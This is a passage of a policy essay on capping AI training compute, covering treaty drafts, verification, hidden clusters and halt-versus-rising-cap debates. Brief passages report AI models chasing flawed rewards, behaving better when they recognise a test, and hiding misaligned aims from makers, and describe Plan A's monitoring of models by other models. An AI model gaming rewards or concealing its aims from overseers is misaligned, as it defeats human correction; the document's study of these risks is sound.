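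backslashN considered the disclosure really bad news for agreements that depend on verifying compute. Plan A, for instance, would make new algorithms public on the theory that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to use them. The less compute a frontier model needs, the sooner that theory fails. Another commenter drew a narrower conclusion, that secret projects are easier than Plan A's designers assumed and that the pause could therefore not last as long.

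Nesov replied that the answer depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require. He supposed that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods which became available in 2026 made training about three times more efficient. A developer would then still need 10^26 FLOP to match Fable 5.0, and more to match its successors. Even if these guesses are right, two more years of threefold annual gains would reduce the requirement to about 10^25 FLOP.

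A fixed cap would still slow the frontier. If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. Under a binding cap it grows only threefold, so developers need about two and a half years to make the progress they would otherwise have made in one. If efficiency grows sixfold, they need 1.9 years. If efficiency grows threefold but compute would only have doubled each year without the cap, as public estimates for 2026 suggest it might, they need 1.6 years. The delay is useful, but a government that signed to prevent a certain kind of model would only have postponed it.

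### What counts towards the limit

A limit on training runs needs a definition of a training run, and a narrow one would leave out much of what makes current models capable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines training broadly, as any process that optimises a model's parameters. This covers fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training on tasks, with rewards for success) as well as pretraining. The agreement would count either the equivalent in 16-bit operations or the number of operations actually performed, whichever is higher, so a developer could not fit more training under the limit by switching to lower-precision arithmetic.

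A compute cap that counted only pretraining would miss the capability that models gain from later training. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost identical pretraining loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 had clearly better pretraining, with a loss of 0.876, but scored 137, below both o1 and o3. Kaplan uses such comparisons to make a similar argument against limits based on loss, which does not reflect reinforcement learning at all.

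Shifting compute from pretraining to later stages might also make models less safe. Kaplan expects that developers with a limit on pretraining would apply heavier reinforcement learning to smaller models, and that any flaw in the rewards could then teach a model to chase scores. When Anthropic audited four models that had gone through the same training after pretraining, the score for misbehaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because the largest model also showed the most awareness of being in a test and may have behaved better for that reason. The concern still gives drafters another reason to count all training together, which would remove the incentive to shift compute between stages.

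Without a special rule, somebody could also get around the limit by taking a model that had used far more compute before the agreement and training it further, with new compute up to the full limit. Scher and colleagues therefore treat any training of an older model as post-training, and prohibit post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of their main limit of 10^24.

That separate limit would be less useful alongside a high cap. A tenth of 10^27 is 10^26, more than Anthropic used for most of its 2026 models from start to finish. The parties would need a much smaller fraction, or a rule based on results. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Miotti and colleagues propose a results-based rule that would require a licence for any modification that makes a model more capable. Such a rule would cover small but effective changes, but it would lead to arguments about what counts as more capable.

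The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues also applies the 10^23 FLOP limit to each run, so ten runs in a row could add up to the main limit. It addresses this by requiring written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site for every run above 10^22 FLOP, which either side could refuse.

Compute used to make training data is harder to include. Developers often have one model write text or solve problems and then train another on the results. No parameters change while the first model writes, so even the broad definition doesn't count this as training. Generating a token takes roughly a third as much arithmetic as training a model of the same size on it. A developer who did a 10^27 FLOP training run entirely on text from an equally large model would therefore use about another 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP outside the limit, and more if it discarded most of the drafts. Scher and colleagues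 would let inspectors see the data and code for larger runs and allow only methods on an approved list, including those for generating data. That would restrict how developers make the data, but not how much compute they use to make it.

A training cap also doesn't cover the compute used to run a model. Reasoning models can give better answers if they work on a problem for longer, so an operator can gain some capability without more training. Barnett thinks governments might have to monitor the use of models if this made them dangerous. He adds that running models for long enough to be dangerous may be practical only in large data centres that inspectors already watch. If it were practical elsewhere, monitoring would be an enormous task, since a model that needed 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few.

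Even a well-defined cap requires someone to count the compute used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that none of the European Union, the United States and Britain had an independent technical means of checking the compute figures that developers report. Chips could in principle keep the count themselves. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, but they were designed for debugging and would not withstand tampering by a determined owner. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become sufficiently widespread. If the effective size of a permitted run tripled each year, it would grow about 420-fold in five and a half years, the low end of that estimate.

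### Data centres that inspectors don't know about

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: stopping prohibited work on monitored chips, bringing all new chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that are outside monitoring. They argue that the search for hidden chips will fail first as the compute needed for a violation shrinks.

Size matters less for the other tasks because inspectors know which chips to check. In a monitored building, they can check each chip however small the prohibited run is, and cut the power as a last resort. New chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all the most advanced ones, three firms produce the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines used to produce them. But finding an unknown building depends on what it looks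 like from outside and how much power it draws.

Satellites can identify data centres down to about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. This limit comes from tests of an automated classifier, which recognised every data centre in its sample above that size and missed every one below it. A steady 10-megawatt load is noticeable in electricity records, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also produce one. An installation of 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

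Sales records help fill the gap. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It has identified the buildings for just 15%, although it was looking only for the largest sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. A million chips in one place would draw about a gigawatt and be almost impossible to miss, so the greater worry is that they are spread over many smaller sites.

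These limits are uncertain. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study using public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to do much better. But the figure is for a building that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave out legal and political obstacles, such as a government that won't let foreigners into its military sites.

When an agreement is signed, a high cap is easier to verify than a low one. MIRI accepts this in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, although it prefers a cap of 10^24 FLOP. Under its plan, the largest cluster that could escape monitoring is 16 H100s, which would take 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP at full theoretical speed. MIRI admits that inspectors probably couldn't find every cluster of that size, but it chose the low limit because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous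 model needs, and a limit that turned out too high could be disastrous.

A high cap also loses its advantage over time if the parties care about what a model can do, not just how much compute trained it. Suppose they fear a model as capable as one trained with 10^27 FLOP on the day they sign. A secret project would initially need about 79,000 H100s at 40% utilisation to train it within a year. If training efficiency triples each year, the requirement falls below 10,000, the size that satellites reliably spot, in just under two years, and to about 2,900 after three. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, the requirement falls below 10,000 after 14 months and to about 370 after three years.

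Inspectors could still confirm at that point that nobody had exceeded 10^27, but this would no longer show that the feared model didn't exist. If the parties lowered the cap to keep up, it would be harder to verify, because they would have to search for clusters that satellites can't reliably find.

Anthropic's figures suggest that the choice may come soon. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in less than ten months. A secret project would also need Anthropic's methods, which the company does not publish, and it would probably waste a lot of compute on failed attempts. Faster chips would let it fit the same computing power into a smaller building. Barnett adds that better ways of splitting a run across sites could let many small clusters do the work of a large one, and mentions limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters as a possible response.

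### Would a limit on compute slow down better algorithms?

The best reply is that finding efficiency gains also takes computing power. Researchers have to test ideas before relying on them, and many that work in small experiments fail in large ones. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* cites an earlier estimate that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments, not to the final training of its models.

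Some innovations also bring large gains only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. Mixture of experts, which uses only part of the network for each token, might make training 1.1 times more efficient at 10^20 FLOP but four times more efficient at 10^25. Part of the measured progress would then come from larger runs, and would slow once runs stopped growing.

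An experiment reported in September 2026 fits this idea. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP. Better data made training 12 times more efficient over the period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. Together, these gains amount to a factor of about 44 in six years, or less than twofold a year. A threefold yearly gain would have given a factor of 729. Some of the gap may come from progress that appears only at larger scale or from methods that companies keep secret. The experiment also did not include reinforcement learning.

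There is evidence that much useful research needs very little compute. Barnett (2025) investigated how much compute went into developing the innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the innovations needed fewer than eight H100s, or around 10^21 FLOP in total. A cap on large training runs would not have affected that work.

A high cap also does little to slow research, even though research depends on compute, because it limits only the size of the largest run. A developer under a cap of 10^27 could do a hundred experiments at 10^25, or several near the limit, and would lose only the methods that need larger runs. It would also have spare chips and a strong reason to use them for research on efficiency.

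A limit on total research compute would address this more directly. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they divide their compute, that auditors check the figures, and that companies then move most of it away from research on more capable models. In their example, such research initially takes 64% of a company's compute, and they roughly estimate that capping that share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They don't think a year is enough, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable.

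### Restrictions on research

Scher and colleagues would go further and prohibit research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or the agreement harder to verify. They argue that if only compute is limited, AI can keep improving through better algorithms. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, inspectors have to monitor clusters a third the size each year, until even ordinary consumer computers are dangerous. Sudden jumps worry them more than steady progress. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Their agreement would exempt narrow uses such as self-driving cars.

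It would be difficult to know whether people were obeying restrictions on frontier AI research. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 measures that might help. They include rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, software that reviews a company's code for prohibited experiments, and auditors who work inside AI companies full time, as American nuclear inspectors have done at power plants since 1978. He estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, which would make verification more manageable. If the research became a crime, he expects effort to fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative.

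Some of the precedents Barnett gives are less encouraging than they sound. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand an inspection of any facility in another member state at short notice, but no state has ever done so. Barnett also points out that researchers could move to countries that don't cooperate, and that governments might refuse to open classified programmes to inspectors even if they had nothing to hide. If AI systems take over most of the research, it will no longer depend on a small number of specialists, and inspectors will have to look for software that anyone can copy.

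A high cap is politically attractive mainly because it wouldn't interrupt developers' work right away. Research restrictions would also remove that advantage, since a ban on better algorithms would interrupt their work immediately. Governments could postpone the ban until the cap started to bind, but by then developers would have had several more years to improve their methods, and Barnett classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse.

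## Should the cap be permanent or rise in agreed steps?

Leaving the cap at 10^27 FLOP would not keep AI where it is, because developers would go on finding ways to get more from the same compute. Suppose the parties decide that effective compute may grow by a factor s each year, while better methods raise efficiency by a factor g. They then have to multiply the cap every year by

s ÷ g.

With g at 3, effective compute triples each year under a fixed cap, so even governments willing to let it double would have to cut the cap by a third each year. They would need to raise the cap only if they wanted effective compute to more than triple. A fixed cap lets models improve at whatever rate researchers achieve, so the debate over permanent and rising caps is mostly about how fast models should improve and what evidence should be required before they do.

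### A halt until someone can show that larger models are safe

Aguirre and MIRI both want a prohibition with no timetable for lifting it. MIRI argues that nobody knows how to make a system much smarter than people do what people want, and that there may be no second attempt after a failure. Its draft agreement starts from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book in which MIRI's Nate Soares and his co-author argue that superintelligence made with anything like today's methods would lead to human extinction. Many experts put the chance nearer 10%, which is still far more than governments accept from other technologies.

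Aguirre argues to leaders who worry more about power than about safety that he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most tasks, to take power away from whoever builds it. In the repeated game, a government that believed this would expect no lasting gain from a breakout and would have no reason to ask for a higher cap, even if it distrusted its rivals.

AI Futures Project prefers a different course, but describes a halt of this kind under the name Plan S. Hamamoto (2026) summarises it in *What Is AI 2040?*, a guide to the scenario. The United States and China stop large training runs and ban research into better algorithms. Existing models keep running, and using the former training chips to run them roughly doubles the amount of AI people can use. Some research continues in secret, at a tenth of its earlier speed or less. If efficiency had been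 tripling every year, a tenth of that pace would be about 12% a year (3^0.1 ≈ 1.12). The parties could then hold effective compute steady by lowering the cap by about a tenth each year, which is much easier to imagine than cutting it to a third each year.

Plan S is also simple, because inspectors have to establish whether anyone is training a large model, and officials don't have to judge which large models are safe. Supporters point to the precedent of human cloning, which biologists have treated as taboo for decades. That comparison is somewhat weak, because no industry had borrowed hundreds of billions of dollars to develop human cloning.

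A halt might give up less than it seems to. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) in a podcast interview that AI frozen at today's abilities would still, over roughly 20 years, change society about as much as the internet did.

Few of these people want a permanent halt. MIRI's agreement is meant to prevent the *premature* creation of superintelligence. The version of Plan S that the AI Futures Project prefers would stop progress for at least three to five years and then resume it slowly. But under a halt, somebody has to make a convincing case before the limit can rise, whereas a schedule raises it by default unless there is a convincing case for stopping.

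### Raising the limit while the agreement lasts

The AI Futures Project published its own recommendation, Plan A, on 9 July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarized the group's view as that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready. The group presents the plan as a story that runs to 2040, in which America chooses wisely and every other country behaves as the group would expect in reality.

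| Year in the story | Limit on AI development |
|---|---|
| 2029 | No new training, while existing models keep running |
| 2030 | Training resumes under a ceiling that both countries raise together |
| 2035 | The ceiling stops at the level of the best human experts |
| 2040 | Regulators loosen the rules and development towards superintelligence resumes |

The first pause is crude because the two governments have little time. Owners of large data centres and their suppliers declare what they have bought and sold, inspectors visit, and devices fitted to the data centres confirm that nobody is training a new model. By the end of the year each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its AI compute.

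When training resumes, companies have to publish nearly all their research so that rivals and outside auditors can see how each model is made. The ceiling applies to what models can do, and the planners would rather reach it with more compute than with better algorithms, because algorithms can leak. Worldwide compute therefore grows to the equivalent of 60 billion H100s by 2034, which at 40% utilisation could together perform 10^27 operations in about 42 seconds. Any FLOP cap that governments could agree on today would mean little in that world.

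Plan A places its second pause at expert level because it expects that people could still control such systems without fully trusting them. The models would work inside guarded data centres while models from other companies and countries monitored them. Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write the scenario, accepts in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that these measures would not contain a superintelligence. The expert-level models would spend the pause working on alignment, the problem of getting AI to want what its makers intend. If they failed to solve it, Kokotajlo says, the pause could continue indefinitely. Plan A therefore includes a halt much like MIRI's, but at a higher level of AI ability and with many more chips in place.

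Alexander gives several reasons not to stop sooner and wait. He worries most that the agreement would collapse before anyone had made use of it. He also expects about 1.5% of existing chips to escape the inspectors, and says the team calculated that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. He adds that ordinary progress will eventually let a university's computers train a dangerous model, after which governments could not verify any agreement between them. Waiting would also leave the world exposed to engineered pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers that better AI might reduce.

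The six authors don't describe this as safe. Their individual estimates of the chance that Plan A would avoid a takeover by hostile AI range from 70 to 81%, according to Hamamoto. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, compared the main options and gave Plan A 72% and an all-out race 25%. He gave no figure for Plan S, so his comparison doesn't help anyone choose between a schedule and a halt.

### Limits that move when safeguards are ready

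On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web reported the proposal in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits would move over time, and developers could pass each one only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

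To place the limits, they suggested a measure put forward by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity shows how uncertain a model is about the next token in a text:

perplexity = e^L

where L is the model's average loss per token. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so the limit would be a floor. Such a floor has a real advantage over a cap in FLOP, because a developer who found a more efficient way to train would reach it sooner, and the parties would not have to keep lowering a number to allow for better algorithms.

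Replying for Anthropic on 4 December, Kaplan published the company's own figures on this measure and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that developers could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o3 support the first objection, because their loss is almost identical even though their capabilities differ. Gaming also looks easy, since a developer could make a model slightly worse at predicting the test text without changing its useful abilities. A limit that combined several measures could reduce both problems, but it would give the parties more to argue about each time someone wanted to exceed it.

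The harder part is deciding when safeguards are adequate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) propose in *How to pace the US frontier* that outside assessors estimate how much risk each company is creating and that the government set a maximum. A company could then advance whenever it had a strong safety case, a documented argument that its system was safe enough. It would also have a reason to use a safer algorithm even if it was ten times less efficient, a choice that a cap in FLOP would discourage.

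Lifland and colleagues give a 1% existential risk per month as an example of a maximum. A company that stayed at that level would create a risk of about 11% over a year (1 − 0.99^12) and about 70% over ten years. The 1% figure is only an illustration, but a limit of this kind depends heavily on a risk estimate that nobody can yet make with any precision. Lifland and colleagues concede that risk assessment is subjective and that a malicious or incompetent government could abuse it.

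They also suggest letting companies automate AI research only with models that had finished training some time earlier, perhaps nine months. This limit would rise without companies having to negotiate or apply for an increase, or officials having to approve one. But it would rise whether or not anyone had learned to make the next generation of models safe.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, would make any tightening conditional. In a comment that Mowshowitz reprints, he suggests that optimists and pessimists agree in advance on events that would show AI had become dangerous, such as a super-pandemic or unemployment above 25%. If enough of them happened, both sides would become more open to slowing down or pausing. Both could accept this because each expects to be proved right. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would keep to such an agreement,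 because developers have already passed many points that people once regarded as obvious warning signs.

### The case against any cap

Many of Plan A's critics think the danger it is meant to prevent isn't coming. The journalist Timothy B. Lee does not believe superintelligence would be close to all-powerful. The writer Ramez Naam argues that returns to AI research diminish too steeply for AI to improve itself explosively. If they are right, slowing AI would sacrifice medical discoveries and economic growth for nothing. Mowshowitz, who thinks they are wrong, agrees that Plan A would be a very large mistake if superintelligence were not coming before 2050.

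Without relying on a forecast, Maxwell Tabarrok questions what anyone could have learned about making Anthropic's Mythos safe if AI development had paused in 2023, when nothing like Mythos existed. He expects companies to keep working on alignment because it has improved along with capability and customers want products that follow instructions. He would want a much clearer view of the risks and solutions before governments restricted what people may do with their own property.

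Naam also objects to the enforcement. He thinks that controls on chips and compulsory openness about research would violate at least the spirit of the US Constitution's protections for speech and against searches. He accepts that the proposal was meant to limit the power of governments, but thinks it would probably lead to authoritarianism.

A high cap is easier to defend against the objection that it wastes the benefits of AI than against the objection that it gives governments too much power. If returns to training compute diminish steeply, few developers will want runs far above 10^27 FLOP, so the cap will do little to limit them. But the inspections would be just as intrusive whether or not returns diminish.

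Other critics expect rivals to cheat, as American officials said Russia had under New START. The worry is reasonable even if Plan A's inspections work as well as hoped. In the story, 1% of the world's AI compute in 2029 is about 2.8 million H100s. A government that gathered that many hidden chips in one place could perform 10^27 operations in about ten days at 40% utilisation. Friedman adds in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that no verification system removes the need for trust, because each side still has to rely on the other's declarations, the inspectors and the monitoring equipment.

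Planned increases partly address the risk of secret training. Under a fixed cap, a secret project takes the lead as soon as it trains a somewhat larger model than the law allows. Under a rising cap, it has to overtake companies that are training openly with nearly all of the world's chips, and according to the summary of Kokotajlo's interview, a project on smuggled chips could not keep pace. But it could copy every method those companies had to publish. A country that holds back while its rival cheats also loses what it could have done in that time, and this loss is greatest for the country in the lead.

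### How long would an agreement last?

The preference for planned increases rests largely on an estimate of how long a deal would hold. According to Friedman, the AI Futures Project estimates about a 48% chance that an agreement like Plan A would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Lifland puts the risk at 35 to 40% within the first five years, with wide error bars, and splits it about equally between the deal ending and the deal continuing but no longer working.

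These numbers imply that such agreements are most likely to fail in their early years. If the risk of failure over five years is 37.5%, then 62.5% of them survive five years and 52% survive ten. An agreement that survived the first five years would have only a 17% chance of failing in the next five.

One reason to expect this is that AI could help enforce the deal. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a LessWrong review, argues that enforcement will be weak at the start but much stronger later, especially once machines can reliably tell when an official is lying. Lifland suspects that a halt would break down sooner than Plan A because it would not produce such tools, though he isn't confident. Friedman replies that monitoring shows whether a state has broken an agreement but gives it no reason to keep one as governments and the balance of power change. The American debt limit supports his point, since Congress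 has often raised it even though it is easy to verify.

Alexander's precedents are mixed. He cites the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which lasted barely two years, and the START treaties, which limited American and Russian arsenals for about three decades. The naval limits lasted nearly 15 years. Plan A needs ten years, which doesn't look hopeless given this history. If each decade carried the same 48% risk, a 30-year halt would have only about a 14% chance of surviving intact, although governments could repair an impaired agreement or sign a new one.

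If the deal is likely to end early, there are arguments both for and against increases. By Lifland's reasoning, if it ended after three years, Plan A would have produced more safety research than a halt, because better models would have helped with the research. But the race would restart with more capable models and many more chips, a danger that Davidson of Forethought describes. Lifland also says that if the risk of collapse were very low, the two plans would be close in value and the halt might be better.

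To get better evidence on this, researchers could add to the arms control agreements that Wan and colleagues sorted the dates on which they ended or stopped working, then separate those that restrained something the parties badly wanted from those that required them to give up nothing they valued. A modest agreement between the United States and China would be a more direct test, if it outlasted a change of president and at least one disputed inspection. Friedman would start with an agreement of that size anyway, such as one on access to declared civilian data centres.

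### Do more capable models help safety research?

Kokotajlo thinks human researchers working alone would probably not solve alignment in a decade. He finds it plausible that they could do it in a few years with a billion expert-level AIs thinking a hundred times faster than people, provided those AIs were aligned and not deceiving anyone. Overall, he thinks the world will not solve the problem in time.

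Soares expects people working with AIs on alignment to settle on wrong answers. He thinks the honest conclusion would be that nobody should build superintelligence with current methods, and that people who had come that far would be unlikely to accept it. He still sees some value in trying Plan A, because it might produce evidence alarming enough to make governments switch to a halt. A commenter in the same debate makes the less pessimistic objection that alignment research is held back by things AI is not good at.

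Tabarrok opposes the plan, but his question about 2023 supports raising the cap, because researchers can study a failure more easily once they have a model that shows it. That argument works best for failures that researchers can observe. Kokotajlo warns that a clever enough model could recognise that its aims differ from its makers' and hide this until it no longer needed to. Researchers who succeed in studying the models of 2026 may therefore learn little about the models that matter most.

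Experiments could narrow this disagreement. Researchers could plant hidden faults in a model, ask a team of AIs to find them, and check whether the AIs find a larger share as they improve. They could also ask AIs for alignment methods, have human experts judge them, and then try the methods on a more capable model to check the experts' judgments. Good results would strengthen the case for raising the cap again. They would not fully answer Soares's concern, which is about models that can recognise the experiment and behave accordingly.

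### Does one increase make the next easier?

A halt gives its parties an obvious rule to defend, what Schelling called a focal point, and they would lose it with the first increase in the cap. One participant in the debate over Plan A made the same point about ability, arguing that scaling beyond today's models would give up a natural stopping place and might weaken the deal. The parties could disagree for a long time about whether models had reached another apparent stopping place, "as good as the best human experts", because models reach expert level in some fields years before others.

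Supporters of planned steps can answer that an increase written into the agreement from the start sets no precedent for unplanned increases. Companies also have less reason to fight a limit they expect to rise, and governments have less reason to leave the agreement. The parties to the ozone treaty changed its schedules many times without losing control of them, although nearly all of those changes tightened the limits.

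The American export limit on fast computers is a less encouraging precedent, because officials and companies came to expect each increase. Developers under a stepped compute cap would probably expect increases too, and might order chips for the next step before anyone had approved it.

The choice depends on whether the people in charge can refuse to allow larger training runs. Three scheduled increases in the limit would not show that they can, because the increases could happen whether the safety reviews were rigorous or empty. A single refusal, upheld against a large company that had already paid for the data centre, would be much better evidence. National regulators could require a safety case for the largest runs now, without an international agreement, and the parties could use the record of refusals when choosing between a fixed cap and a rising one.

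## Which design choices would make the cap harder to raise or leave?

A government can more easily refuse a company its next training run if it cannot grant the request alone. Treaty drafters can therefore give other governments a veto over increases in the cap. But a government that dislikes the result can still leave the treaty, so the veto will restrain it only if it has strong enough reasons to stay. Those reasons depend heavily on who controls the chips.

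### Who may change the number

Two draft treaties with very similar wording have very different voting rules. In the agreement by Scher and colleagues, an Executive Council that at first consists only of the United States and China decides by consensus, so either country can veto a change that the technical staff propose. The other draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of If Anyone Builds It, the book that inspired the first. It gives the decision to a council of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries, which try to reach consensus for 24 hours and then vote by simple majority. No country has a veto, and because ten members make a quorum, as few as six votes could raise or lower the cap.

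| Decision | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It |
|---|---|---|
| Raise or lower the cap | Consensus of the United States and China | Majority of the council |
| Change it in an emergency | Director-general, for 30 days | Director-general, for 30 days |
| Exempt one activity | Technical staff, unless either country vetoes it | Two-thirds of the council |
| Amend the main text | Consensus of the United States and China | Every party |
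| Inspect a suspected site | Consensus of the United States and China | Majority of the council |

Both drafts set the cap at 10^24 FLOP, but the same rules could govern a cap of 10^27.

Under If Anyone Builds It's *Article IV*, exempting a single activity, such as developing a medical model, takes two-thirds of the council, while raising the cap for everyone takes only a majority. A government that narrowly failed to win an exemption might therefore have more success asking for a higher cap. Drafters could easily fix this by requiring at least as many votes for an increase as for an exemption.

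Requiring consensus gives better protection against increases, and Scher and colleagues expect it to help the agreement withstand short-term pressure to relax the limits. But their draft also requires consensus for reductions, and the parties would need to make regular reductions to hold effective compute steady as algorithms improved. A government that was happy for AI to keep improving could veto each reduction without ever having to propose an increase.

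The director-general could also use the emergency power to raise the cap. The power allows immediate changes if waiting would pose a security risk, and neither draft limits it to reductions. A government could argue that a rival outside the agreement was the security risk and ask for a temporary increase. In 30 days, the New Carlisle data centre could perform about 7 × 10^26 operations, so a month is nearly long enough for a training run the size of the cap. The drafters should limit the emergency power to reductions.

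A better rule would require unanimity among the countries with the most chips to raise the cap, but let any one of them lower it temporarily. This would address the slow loss of effect that occurs under a symmetrical veto, which lets any country block reductions as well as increases. But the leading country would fear a reduction aimed at its next model. China, for example, could order one a week before an American company was due to start a training run. The leader would probably insist on some protection, such as advance notice or a minimum below which no country could lower the cap alone.

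### Evidence before an increase

The agreement could also require proof of safety before the parties vote on a higher cap. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews several proposals on the burden of proof, including one from Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety" so that officials do not have to prove danger. Under such a rule, a few years without incident just below the cap would not be enough to justify raising it.

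Nobody yet knows how to produce this evidence. Developers test what their models can do, but Scholefield and colleagues note that rewording a test can significantly change the result. They also note that the UK's AI Security Institute does not think such tests can certify a system as safe. Testing is even harder when the model doesn't exist yet. If officials applied the requirement strictly, the cap would be permanent in practice. If they applied it loosely, developers would file a report before every increase, much as American presidents did for fast computers.

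The choice of judges would matter more than the wording of the standard. An expert panel would be a real obstacle if it could reject an application and the applicant's government could not appoint or dismiss its members. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions that a panel could check, including whether the alignment field has a record of solving problems over several years and whether there is an established consensus that its methods work. Governments might still overrule the panel, as EU fisheries ministers do with their scientists, but they would have to do it in public.

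### What a veto does to an unhappy government

Making the cap harder to leave can also make it harder to raise. Suppose the leading country gets 3 per period under the cap, as in the earlier game, but expects 3.2 from a race because it is confident of winning. Its rival gets 3 under the cap, 2.5 under a higher cap and only 1 in a race. If the rival vetoes an increase, the leader will leave and the rival will get 1, so a rival that foresees this will vote for the higher cap. Now suppose that leaving reduces the leader's payoff by 0.5 per period, perhaps because it loses access to foreign chip factories. The leader then expects only 2.7 from a race, so it stays, and the rival can safely veto the increase.

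Requiring unanimous agreement to raise the cap would restrain a government that wants a higher cap but not badly enough to leave. It may backfire with a more determined government, which would have to leave if any other member refused. A negotiated increase might at least have given the other members something in return, such as more inspections.

Governments also need a way to settle smaller disputes before anyone threatens to leave. A critic of the AI Futures Project's Plan A says it lacks one. In the plan's scenario, the American and Chinese presidents settle a disagreement over a new training method by threatening and yelling at each other, and if that fails, the only step the plan describes is destroying data centres. The critic expects governments to refuse a deal with nothing in between. One of the plan's authors replied that even this loose arrangement would be better than no deal,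 and asked for better proposals.

Scher and colleagues propose that a government accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, after which the accuser can go to the Executive Council. But the council needs consensus, so the United States or China could probably block a finding against itself. The parties could instead borrow the WTO's rule and let the inspectors' findings stand unless every member voted to reject them.

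### A review before the cap binds

The best time to argue about the cap is before it restricts anyone. The parties could agree that a review would be triggered when the largest training run reached a fixed fraction of the cap. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, a trigger at one-tenth of the cap gives ln 10 ÷ ln 5 = 1.43 years, or about 17 months, of warning before a run reaches the cap, and a trigger at one-third gives about eight months. The last two columns show when a party would be free of the cap if it gave notice of withdrawal on the day of the trigger.

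| Trigger | Warning | With 12 months' notice, free | With 24 months' notice, free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/25 of the cap | 24 months | 12 months before the cap is reached | the day the cap is reached |
| 1/10 | 17 months | 5 months before | 7 months after |
| 1/3 | 8 months | 4 months after | 16 months after |
| 1/2 | 5 months | 7 months after | 19 months after |

An earlier trigger gives the review more time. Seventeen months should be enough for safety studies, negotiations and a vote in a national legislature, while eight would be tight. But an early warning also helps a government plan its exit. If the agreement required 12 months' notice and had a trigger at one-tenth of the cap, a government could give notice at the trigger and leave before the cap limited its training runs. The notice period would hold such a government to the cap only if it were longer than the warning.

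The drafters could require two years' notice, or provide that no withdrawal takes effect until a year after frontier training has reached the cap, regardless of when the party gave notice. The second rule would still work if training compute began to grow faster or slower. It would also make governments more reluctant to sign, because they could not be sure of leaving quickly in an emergency.

Slower growth in training compute would leave more time between each trigger and the cap. If compute grows fourfold a year, the low end of Epoch AI's range, it would take about 20 months to reach the cap from the trigger at one-tenth of it, and about nine and a half months from the trigger at one-third. If compute only doubles each year, it would take about 40 months and 19 months.

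Most proposals set reviews by the calendar. Scher and colleagues would hold a conference every three years, but if training compute grows fivefold a year, the largest run would become 125 times bigger between conferences. They accept that the interval may need to be shorter. Scholefield and colleagues report that Miotti and Wasil want at least one meeting a year, and that Heim and Koessler would revise regulatory thresholds as often as every couple of months. Training compute would grow by about 31% in two months. Such frequent reviews suit a reporting threshold, but for a cap they would give companies six chances a year to ask for an increase.

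A trigger works only if somebody knows how large the largest run is. Outside estimates are too rough, as GPT-6 Astra shows, so developers would have to report their training compute and inspectors would have to check it. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the properties of a training run, and the size and speed of the computing resources behind it, among the claims that a verification system could confirm. A second trigger based on the size of data centres would give earlier warning, because companies order the chips long before starting the run.

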